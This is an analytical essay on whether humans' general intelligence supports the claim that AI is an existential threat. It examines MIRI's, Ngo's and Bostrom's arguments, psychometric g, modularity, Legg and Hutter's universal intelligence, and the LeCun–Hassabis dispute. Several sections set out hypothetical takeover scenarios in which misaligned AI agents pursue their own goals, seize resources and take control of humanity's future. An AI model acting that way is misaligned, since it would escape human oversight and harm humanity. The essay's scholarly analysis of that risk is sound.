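# Does human general intelligence show that AI is an existential threat?

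## The argument from human general intelligence to existential threat

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction often begin with the fact that humans can write software, operate on hearts and fly to the moon, although their distant ancestors never needed to do any of these things. Whatever makes this possible is usually called general intelligence. If engineers gave a machine the same ability, or more of it, the argument goes, humans might end up like chimpanzees today, dependent on a cleverer species leaving room for them. Defenders and critics disagree about nearly every step of this argument, and sometimes about what the steps are.

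### Soares's four claims

A clear statement of the starting point comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, a short essay setting out what he saw as the most important premises behind the group's work. The first is that people have a "very general ability" to solve problems and reach their goals, one that works in many different domains. He calls this ability intelligence, or general intelligence, and admits that he has no formal definition of it. (Psychologists often use the same phrase for a statistical factor behind scores on mental tests, which is a different thing.)

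The claim is about breadth. Ten years later Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the book's online supplement, illustrates the claim with two animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles under the sea, but either would die in the other's element. People fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale, inside metal shells that they designed themselves. The page also includes the caveats that humans cannot learn to play chess as well as the best chess programs and that generality comes in degrees.

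Some people doubt that humans have general intelligence at all. Soares mentions the economist Robin Hanson, who has defended versions of the view that humans have only special-purpose modules. If that is right, computers will keep improving at narrow tasks such as chess or driving but will never acquire general intelligence, because it doesn't exist. Soares finds this implausible given how readily people master domains that were "utterly foreign to our ancestors". He expects general intelligence to consist of several interacting faculties, and his argument doesn't require it to be one simple thing. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* (2016) argues that because humans never evolved separate modules for theoretical physics, software engineering and heart surgery, a fairly small set of adaptations must be behind all three.

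Soares draws two conclusions from his first claim. The first is that humans came to dominate other species because they were more intelligent, and that strength and agility had little to do with it. The second is that building general intelligence may be manageable. Some key part of it evolved in the few million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor, which "suggests there may exist a relatively short list of key insights" that would let people build it. The hedges "suggests" and "may" are appropriate, because the essay offers this as a reason to think the task is manageable, not as a proof.

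Neither of these gets anyone to an existential threat, and Soares does not pretend otherwise. He adds three more claims:

- AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans.
- If people create highly intelligent AI systems, the decisions of those systems will shape the future.
- Such systems will not be beneficial by default. A good outcome requires solving technical problems over and above the problem of making AI more capable.

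He presents all four as premises and pairs each with at least one "alternative view" on which it is false. He is least certain whether an AI system could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage over humanity, though he still expects the answer to be a clear yes.

Soares's official conclusion is modest. At the end, he combines the four claims to argue that artificial intelligence is *important*. He then writes that superintelligent systems will have either an extremely positive or an extremely negative impact, and that "it is up to us to decide which". A reader who accepts all of this should conclude that there is a serious danger that people might still avert, but one who accepts only the first claim would need the other three to reach that conclusion.

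### Existential threats, superintelligence and agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential threat in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). It is a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its chances of a desirable future. Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity could also stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects.

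Whether a threat is existential depends heavily on permanence. In the earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom calls a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade extremely horrible but classes it as an endurable risk, since humanity could eventually recover. A machine takeover that people reversed after ten years would presumably also be endurable.

A superintelligence, again in Bostrom's sense, is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "superhuman AI" from "superintelligence" on the supplement page *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025). They call a system superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and finding out what is true, and superintelligent only if whole groups of humans cannot compete with it in any practically important domain.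 They think an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent in this sense.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, rather than only answering when someone asks. An agent does not need feelings. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and switches at once to another plan if an opponent blocks the first. Agents whose goals conflict with what their makers or humanity want are *misaligned*.

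### Why the bare inference fails

With these terms in hand, the shortest version of the argument looks like this:

> Humans have a general ability to solve problems.
> Therefore, a machine version of that ability will soon be an existential threat.

We can call this argument the bare inference. An argument is valid if it is impossible for its premises to be true and its conclusion false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* explains. A common way to make "impossible" precise is to use possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. In a valid argument, the conclusion is true in every possible world where the premises are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* (2005), most accounts of validity require this and more. So a single possible world where the premise is true and the conclusion is false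 is enough to show that the bare inference is invalid.

Such worlds are easy to find, and Soares's list of alternative views supplies most of them. In one, people are exactly as versatile as they are here, but the algorithms behind their versatility are so complicated that nobody manages to program them for many centuries. The premise is true in that world and the conclusion is false. Strictly speaking, this one counterexample is enough, but the other worlds are worth considering because the argument fails at a different point in each.

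In one, engineers build the machine within a few years and then hit a ceiling, because human brains turn out to be close to the best that physics allows. The world gains a supply of competent artificial colleagues. (A billion copies of a competent colleague might be a problem too, so this world also needs the copies to be few or expensive.)

In another, the machines far exceed human abilities but have no goals of their own. They answer questions when someone asks and otherwise sit idle. How safe that world is depends on the people asking the questions.

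Alternatively, the machines might have the same goals as we do. Soares describes the hopeful view that, just as humans have grown more peaceful and tolerant as they have grown smarter, AI will get better at working out human values and acting on them. He objects that a system could work out what people want without being motivated to do it. This objection may well be right about the actual world, but it does not rule out a possible world in which machines share our goals.

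Machines whose goals clash with ours also might not win. The environment may be so competitive that even a highly intelligent machine has to trade with humans and take part in their economy. Or the machines might seize a good deal of power and do terrible harm but be gone within ten years, which Bostrom would class as endurable.

None of these worlds has to be likely, and some may look far-fetched by now, so it is rather easy to show that the bare inference is invalid. Very few arguments about the future are valid in this sense, and someone who says "look what human intelligence did to the gorillas" probably does not mean that the conclusion follows necessarily. We can instead read the argument as inductive, with the premise meant to make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, all swans observed so far have been white, and Smoothy is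 a swan, so Smoothy is white. The observations support that conclusion even though Smoothy may turn out to be black.

Read this way, the fact that humans are general reasoners is, on its own, weaker evidence than it may seem. It counts against worlds like Hanson's, in which there is no generality for a machine to acquire. But humans are general reasoners in all of the worlds just described, both safe and dangerous, so learning that they are doesn't change the relative odds of those worlds. Changing those odds requires more evidence. Some of it may be further detail about the human case, such as how quickly the ability evolved or what people did with it, but the rest has to come from elsewhere.

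### The missing premises, and who supplies them

Ruling out the safe worlds takes six further premises: that engineers can build general intelligence into machines, that they will do so soon, that machines will far exceed the human level, that better problem-solving brings power over the world, that the machines' goals will conflict with ours, and that the resulting loss of control would be permanent and bad enough to count as existential. The number of premises is partly a matter of choice. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct the argument with two, and Joseph Carlsmith's well-known version also has six but divides the argument differently.

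The writers who take the danger most seriously do supply premises of this kind. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), for example, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo starts from the short version, which he calls the "second species" argument, and then says what is wrong with it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a human's, though definitions differ.) The argument is that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. AIs will eventually be better than humans at the tasks by which humans keep that control. If the AIs don't want to obey, humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem.

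Ngo thinks this argument is plausible and should be taken very seriously, but says it relies on "several vague concepts and intuitions". He replaces it with four premises. They are that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that their goals will be misaligned with human ones, and that developing such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future. He claims only that there is a significant chance of all this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it.

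At the end of his report, Ngo ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, given the ones before it. Superior intelligence comes first, followed by control, misalignment, and agency. He worries that his arguments about what AGIs will want may rely too heavily on anthropomorphism. He also writes that humans succeeded not through intelligence alone but also through "our relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which we wouldn't have gotten anywhere. If that's right, general intelligence was not sufficient for dominance even in the one case where we know it led there, which is a reason for caution about inferring a threat from general intelligence alone.

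Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic than Ngo, but the supplement to their book also lists more than one basic claim. The claims are that AI will probably at some point achieve whatever lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, that it will at some point surpass humans, and that powerful AIs will probably have goals of their own and pursue them stubbornly, because doing so is useful for a wide range of tasks. The supplement introduces the list with "claims like", so it isn't meant to be complete. Another page of the supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, points to the chapters of the book that make the rest of the argument. Chapter 4 argues that the machines' goals would not be what any human intended, chapter 5 that the machines would do better by taking the resources humans live on, and chapter 6 that they would be able to take them.

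Set against the six missing premises, the three lists come out as follows.

| Missing premise | Soares, 2015 | Ngo, 2020 | Supplement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can build the ability | Claim 2, with support from claim 1 | Part of premise 1 | On the list |
| They will do so soon | No date in the claims | No date | "At some point" |
| Machines will go far beyond the human level | Claim 2 | Premise 1 | On the list, without "far" |
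| Better problem-solving brings power | Claim 3 | Premise 4 | Chapter 6 of the book |
| The machines' goals will conflict with ours | Claim 4 | Premises 2 and 3 | Goals on the list; conflict in chapters 4 and 5 |
| The loss would be existential | Not a separate claim | Part of premise 4 | Chapters 5 and 6 |

The row about timing differs from the others because none of the three lists includes a date. The argument can in a sense do without "soon", since an existential threat two hundred years away would still be an existential threat, but it would lose its urgency. MIRI's views on timing have changed a lot, while its view of human intelligence has not. In 2015 Soares thought that human-equivalent machines were likely within a century, and *Why AI Safety?* said that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 or 150 years away. By 2025, MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that it would be uncomfortable ruling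 out such AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Humans were just as general in 2015 as in 2025, so whatever justified the change was evidence about machines.

*The Problem* is also the best evidence that the bare inference is not MIRI's considered position. Its case for the danger has four numbered parts (a fifth is about policy): AI progress will not stop at the human level, superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way, it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and it would be lethally dangerous if it did. MIRI divides the last part into a motive to wipe humanity out and the ability to do it. None of the numbered points is that humans are general reasoners. Even if they all fail, these are arguments for the premises missing from the bare inference, so a critic who refutes only that inference has refuted an argument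 that the main defenders do not rely on.

The better critics seem to focus on questions other than whether human intelligence is general. A Lawfare review of the 2025 book, for example, calls its central thesis unproven and says that the risk depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

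The six premises may also be the wrong ones to worry about. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, together with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. This danger does not require a machine to go rogue, and Nielsen thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk because they find rogue machines implausible. Ngo also allows for misuse, and for AI shifting the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. If Nielsen is right, even the world of brilliant question-answerers without goals would not be safe, and people might be little safer if the premise about conflicting goals were false.

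## What it means to call human problem-solving general

Soares's "very general ability" is hard to define partly because "general" has several meanings. Psychologists use the word for a statistical factor behind test scores, while Soares means the range of things that members of one species can do. Some AI researchers mean that a brain could in principle compute anything a computer can, and others mean an agent that would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Humans are general in only some of these senses, and much of the public disagreement about AGI comes from people using the word differently.

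### The g factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who scores above average in verbal reasoning, for example, will probably do so in numerical reasoning too. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, describe it as one of the most replicated findings in psychology. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* adds that it holds across cultures and populations.

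Charles Spearman, who noticed the pattern in schoolchildren's grades, explained it by splitting each test score into two parts, as *The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children* recounts. One part reflects a general factor, *g*, that all the tests have in common, and the other is specific to the test. In symbols,

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + s_i$$

where $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, $g$ is that person's standing on the general factor, $s_i$ is the specific part, and $\lambda_i$, the *loading*, is the strength of the link between the test and $g$. Scale the scores and $g$ so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and assume that the specific parts have nothing to do with $g$ or with one another. The correlation between two tests is then the average of $(\lambda_1 g + s_1)(\lambda_2 g + s_2)$ over the population. Every term containing an $s$ averages out to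 zero, which leaves $\lambda_1 \lambda_2$. So tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With ten tests the model has to fit 45 correlations using only ten loadings, so it can fail. When it does, psychologists usually add narrower factors (for verbal or spatial ability, say) underneath *g*.

This makes *g* a useful summary, but it is harder to say whether *g* is also a cause. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with two comparisons. Several thermometers rise and fall together because temperature drives them all. An economic index also summarises numbers that move together, but nobody thinks the index causes them to move. A good statistical fit does not show which of these *g* resembles. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes the psychologist van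 Bork and colleagues, who object that any data with a positive manifold will support a model with a general factor, whether or not one exists.

There are at least two ways to get the same correlations without a general ability. One is sampling, the idea from the 1910s and 1920s that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. Suppose a mind consists of 100 unrelated small processes, all equally important, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests will then share about 36 processes and correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Schmank and colleagues defend process overlap theory, a related modern idea in which the shared processes are mostly executive ones, such as those that control attention. Critics of sampling reply that brain damage sometimes impairs one very specific ability, which is hard to explain if every ability uses many of the same processes.

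The other is mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues borrowed from models of ecosystems. Each ability grows towards its own ceiling, and growth in one helps growth in the others. For example, a child who knows more words finds it easier to reason, and so learns still more words. Adult abilities will correlate even if their ceilings are completely unrelated. In the simplest case, where all the abilities help each other equally, the model implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so we couldn't tell the two apart from test scores collected on a single day.

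Testing the same people twice might help distinguish mutualism from *g* theory. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies improved more in abstract reasoning, and people who started out reasoning better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this result, but *g* theory does not. This is only one study of two abilities, and van der Maas and colleagues think all three explanations may be partly right.

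The outcome of this debate hardly matters to the argument about AI, because *g* concerns differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate, so *g* would disappear, yet humanity could still do surgery and build rockets. Conversely, a rodent species that could only dig, sniff and hoard would have a strong *g* factor if its healthier members did all three better, despite its narrow range of abilities. Explaining differences between people also may not explain how a mind works. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the amount of training may explain why some people beat others at chess but explains almost nothing about how anybody plays it. So debunking *g* does not refute Soares's claim, and IQ research does not support it either.

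### Versatility, modules and transfer

The main alternative to Soares's explanation of human versatility is a view like Hanson's, that the mind is a set of modules that each evolved for a particular job.

The best-known evidence for modules comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, people must turn over A and 7, but most choose wrongly. Suppose instead that the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, and each card shows a person's drink or age. Most people then correctly check the beer drinker and the underage person, though the logic is the same. The evolutionary psychologist Leda Cosmides concluded that humans have specialised machinery for catching people who break social rules, and little general ability to reason with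 "if".

This may well explain why one version feels easier, but not how anyone solves the other, as Wason evidently did. Modules for spotting cheats and recognising faces also don't enable anyone to perform heart surgery unless something combines them or puts them to new uses. Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) made the idea famous, applied it mainly to perception and language, and he thought central reasoning was not modular. People could be versatile even if their minds are modular, since versatility concerns what they manage to do and modularity is a hypothesis about the machinery inside.

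Experiments on far transfer, meaning the effect of training in one skill on unrelated skills, are a greater embarrassment to some ideas of general intelligence. If intelligence worked like a muscle, exercising it on anything should strengthen it for everything. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, had a student practise repeating back strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, largely by recoding them as running times, since he was a keen runner. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could manage about six. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010), in *Putting Brain Training to the Test*, gave 11,430 people six weeks of computerised brain training. The participants got better at the exercises but not at other tests, even closely related ones. Van der Maas and colleagues likewise say that transfer in cognitive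 development is often weak and limited to related abilities. (Mutualism can live with this, because weak links between a few abilities are enough to produce the positive manifold.)

These results are strong evidence against the idea that general ability works like a muscle, but not against human versatility. The student who memorized 79 digits could presumably have learned letters too, with another 230 hours and a suitable code. People seem to carry from one domain to the next mostly the ability to start again, and to invent or borrow something that makes the new domain tractable. The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* describes humans as "self-reprogramming" in this sense. People make words, mathematical concepts and methods, and then think with them. They get many of these from other people, living and dead. The essay concludes that it is confused to treat general problem-solving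 as something a system either has or lacks, since there is no principled place to draw the line.

Humans are highly versatile, but they need a lot of practice to master each skill. A surgeon needs more than a decade of training, and that training will not make them any better at plumbing.

### Computing anything in principle

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. It can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper and patience could follow the rules of any Turing machine by hand, so in a clear sense humans can compute anything computable.

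In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued that the brain is general. According to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he meant general "in the Turing Machine sense", meaning that a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that brains and AI foundation models are both approximate Turing machines.

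Calling humans approximate Turing machines is a rather weak description of what makes them special. A cheap laptop from 1995 is also an approximate Turing machine, and it posed no threat to anyone. The laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to write the program first.

Hassabis's claim is stronger than that because it is about learning, and taken literally it is too strong. For any fixed program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, it is easy to write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. If a brain is also a computable process, then each of us has a sequence like this that we would never learn to predict. Hassabis presumably meant something looser, such as that people could understand any subject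 if they had enough time and someone to teach them. That may be true, but enough time could be a million years, and a machine that took that long to understand biology would not be much of a danger.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most ambitious definition of general intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. (Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind.) Their informal definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version takes the widest range they could reasonably define:

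$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. What goes on inside it is irrelevant.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a maze. It contains the goal as well, since it determines which actions bring reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate (chance included) and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
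- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. The sum $\Upsilon$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

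Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for $k$ = 1 to 4, and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a foundation for defining intelligence.

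The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. A trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit at least some regularities almost anywhere. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, which no computer could do. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable either, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly for a real agent, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning it into a practical test "is not straightforward".

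Legg and Hutter do not know how general humans are by this standard. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain handles input from human sense organs and is therefore "quite specialised". They suggest that humans might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. If so, the measure is a poor guide to who would win a contest for control of the Earth, because the Earth is one very complicated environment with a minute weight in the sum. *general intelligence is not that definite* also objects that calling a real mind a "computable approximation" of something like AIXI leaves out nearly everything that makes the mind work. It compares this to calling a single theorem an approximation to a grand formula for mathematics.

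Some critics have said that universal intelligence is impossible because of the No Free Lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method does better than any other when you average over all possible problems and count each one equally. For example, suppose a light has been on for three days running, and you want to predict whether it will be on tomorrow. Of the 16 possible four-day records of on and off, only two begin with three days on, and one of those ends with on and the other with off. If all 16 records are equally likely, the light is as likely to be off tomorrow as on, so any method of prediction will be right half the time.

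The result depends on the assumption that the records are equally likely, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out. In reality, lights that have been on for three days are usually on because somebody left them on. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem can't apply to their measure, since they do not weight environments equally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the practical point that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. So the theorem rules out a learner that beats its rivals on average over every logically possible problem, but not one that beats humans at everything humans do. If it did rule that out, a similar argument would show, falsely, that humans cannot be better than goldfish at solving problems in general.

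### LeCun, Hassabis and Magnus Carlsen

Hassabis was answering Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans' impression of being general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, saying "We suck" at it because people don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the 747.

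Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which holds that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". They argue that Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the greatest chess player ever, is clearly not good at chess compared with the best computers, and only looks good because other people are worse. It is not even very hard to write a program that beats him. They also mention that many animals can echolocate, which humans cannot do to a high level. In their view, humans are superb at adapting, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

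The chess example shows that people play far below the best possible chess. It is less clear what it shows about generality, which concerns how many different things someone can do, not how well they do each one. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess, while Carlsen can also drive a car, learn a language and give interviews. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that doing many things badly should not count as general, and this objection has some merit. But if being general requires performing near the limit of what is possible at every task, no finite creature will ever qualify, so calling one "not general" is uninformative.

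The claim that humans are specialised also depends on which tasks count as ones "we evolved to address". Humans did not evolve to write software, so if that puts software outside the range, they are good at something beyond it. But if software counts because it uses evolved skills like planning and abstract thought, the range is enormous, and Soares could readily agree that humans are specialised in it.

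Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that they have not confused the two concepts, because they think humans have neither. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they call far from obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. In their view, we think we have no blind spots because we don't notice them.

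The arithmetic is right, but most of the functions people can't learn aren't worth learning. A function that takes the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions and returns a single yes or no is a table with about a billion entries. Nearly all such tables are random noise, and the only way to describe one is to copy it out in full. Being unable to learn them is a real limitation, but every finite machine has it, including a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which would also represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible functions. So the argument can't show that humans lack whatever makes a superintelligence dangerous unless it also shows that a superintelligence lacks it.

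Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against definitions like Legg and Hutter's on the grounds that resources are limited. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This would be decisive if all the tasks mattered equally and each needed its own supply. But Legg and Hutter's measure gives tasks unequal weights, which add up to no more than 1. A finite number of the simplest environments therefore carry all but an arbitrarily small part of the weight, though that number may still be too large to be practical. Tasks also don't each need their own supply if one skill serves many of them, as reading does. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and warn that it can hurt when they compete.

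The remaining question is whether specialized AI systems will outperform general ones, which is a reasonable question about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that they will, and cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They could be right about this no matter how general humans are.

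### Which sense the danger argument needs

Whether a machine could threaten humanity depends on how it compares with people at the skills they use to keep control of the world: science, engineering, persuasion, strategy, and perhaps hacking. It would not need a high *g* factor, which isn't even defined for a single individual. Being a Turing machine in principle would not be enough, and doing well in every computable environment would be far more than it needed. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this kind of argument in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* If you are better than your sister at composing and she is better at writing novels, there may be no answer to who is smarter. But if she is better at two thousand things and you are better at one, it seems silly to insist that you are equals. The supplement argues that the danger comes from AIs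 that surpass humans at "skills of immense practical importance", which does not require measuring intelligence on a single scale.

Versatility is the closest of the four senses, then, but the argument needs machines to be versatile, and only as versatile as the contest requires. We can learn from the human case how a machine might become that versatile. The most useful distinction here is Richard Ngo's, between systems that people optimise separately for each task and systems that can take on new tasks with little or no specific training, by generalising from earlier experience. He compares the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology, though someone still has to design each use of it. His example of generalisation is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned only to predict the next word in a text, and then set records on several other language tasks without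 specific training for them.

Ngo sees a spectrum between training an AI on a task and relying on it to generalise from other experience. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then faced humans, who play differently, which could count as one task or two. He expected the task-based approach to go a long way wherever data is plentiful, including in much of medicine, law and mathematics. But running a company depends on the industry, the staff, the competitors and what governments will do over the next few decades. Nobody can simulate all of that, and there are too few chief executives to learn from by trial and error. For jobs like this, he thought, AIs would need to generalise from very different experience. Humans already do this, since evolution and childhood prepared them for adult work mostly by training them on other things.

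If Ngo is right, human versatility is evidence that the second approach can work. Humans need more specific training than his description of that approach suggests, as the surgeon and the student with the digits show. But they need far less than the reinforcement learning systems of 2020, which often took billions of steps to learn much simpler tasks. A machine that could learn any new profession from a few years of experience, and could get that experience quickly or share it among many copies, would not need to know how to do everything at the start.

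Someone can deny that humans are general and still accept that AI is dangerous. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that humanity is "still *quite useful*" without being general, so an AI does not have to be general to be groundbreaking and powerful either. They reject AGI as a goal for the field and propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans cannot do at all. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is a more demanding target than most definitions of AGI. Such a system could, by definition, learn to outdo people at persuasion, military strategy and AI research. If it had done all of this, it would be more or less a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. LeCun seems to accept this. A LessWrong discussion, *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, quotes him as saying that there is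 no such thing as AGI but that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

If anything, the example of Carlsen supports the worry that AI is an existential threat. If even the best human is far from the limit of what is possible at chess, it would be surprising if humans were near the limit at everything else.

Specialisation could still make some difference to the risk. A set of separate systems for tasks like folding proteins and folding laundry, connected by engineers who decide what each may do, sounds easier to control than one system that learns whatever it needs. Eric Drexler has argued that task-based systems will eventually be superhuman across a range of complex tasks. If that happened, people might never need to build a single general system. Ngo is sceptical, citing jobs like the chief executive's. Someone could also use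 a collection of specialised systems to do harm. But this argument is about how people will design AI, and they could choose either design whether or not the human mind is a collection of specialised abilities.

LeCun's reasons for not worrying about AI mostly don't depend on his rejection of general intelligence. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). On the podcast where he dismissed general intelligence, he also said that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things". That argument is about what machines will want, and it would be just as strong if humans were as general as Hassabis thinks.

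## Whether an ability that evolved can also be engineered

The bare inference gives no reason to think that people can build general intelligence. The most obvious reason is that natural selection produced it without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This argument is about fifty years old and intuitively appealing, but its early defenders overlooked that anyone able to ask how intelligence arose would find that it had evolved, however unlikely that was.

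### The argument from evolution

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) argued that when we find something that evolved, we can be sure that designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects proved possible for heavier-than-air bodies long before people managed it. Within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, people were flying far better than any bird. Moravec blamed the slow progress of AI mainly on slow computers. He thought they needed to be a hundred thousand to a million times faster, much as early aircraft needed stronger engines.

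*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a file of one reader's notes on a paper by Moravec, objects that nobody could guarantee human-level intelligence from the ideas of the time, even with a billion times the processing power. It adds that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". If anything, the second point supports Moravec's conclusion, because it means that engineers have options that natural selection lacks.

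Flight is a good example for Moravec's side. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary sceptic objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers can hardly expect to build a flying machine quickly. But someone who expected aeroplanes once engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight would have forecast their arrival rather well. However, we choose flight as an example knowing that engineers succeeded. Evolution also produced animals that heal and reproduce, which cars still can't do.

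The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a tidier form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts it roughly like this:

> Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
> If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
> Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He counts disasters and a decision not to build AI among the things that might prevent it. He then suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "produced human-level intelligence" in both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, since we would only have to match an ordinary physical process. But people who think evolution needed extraordinary luck will now reject the first premise instead, so the disagreement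 remains.

### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

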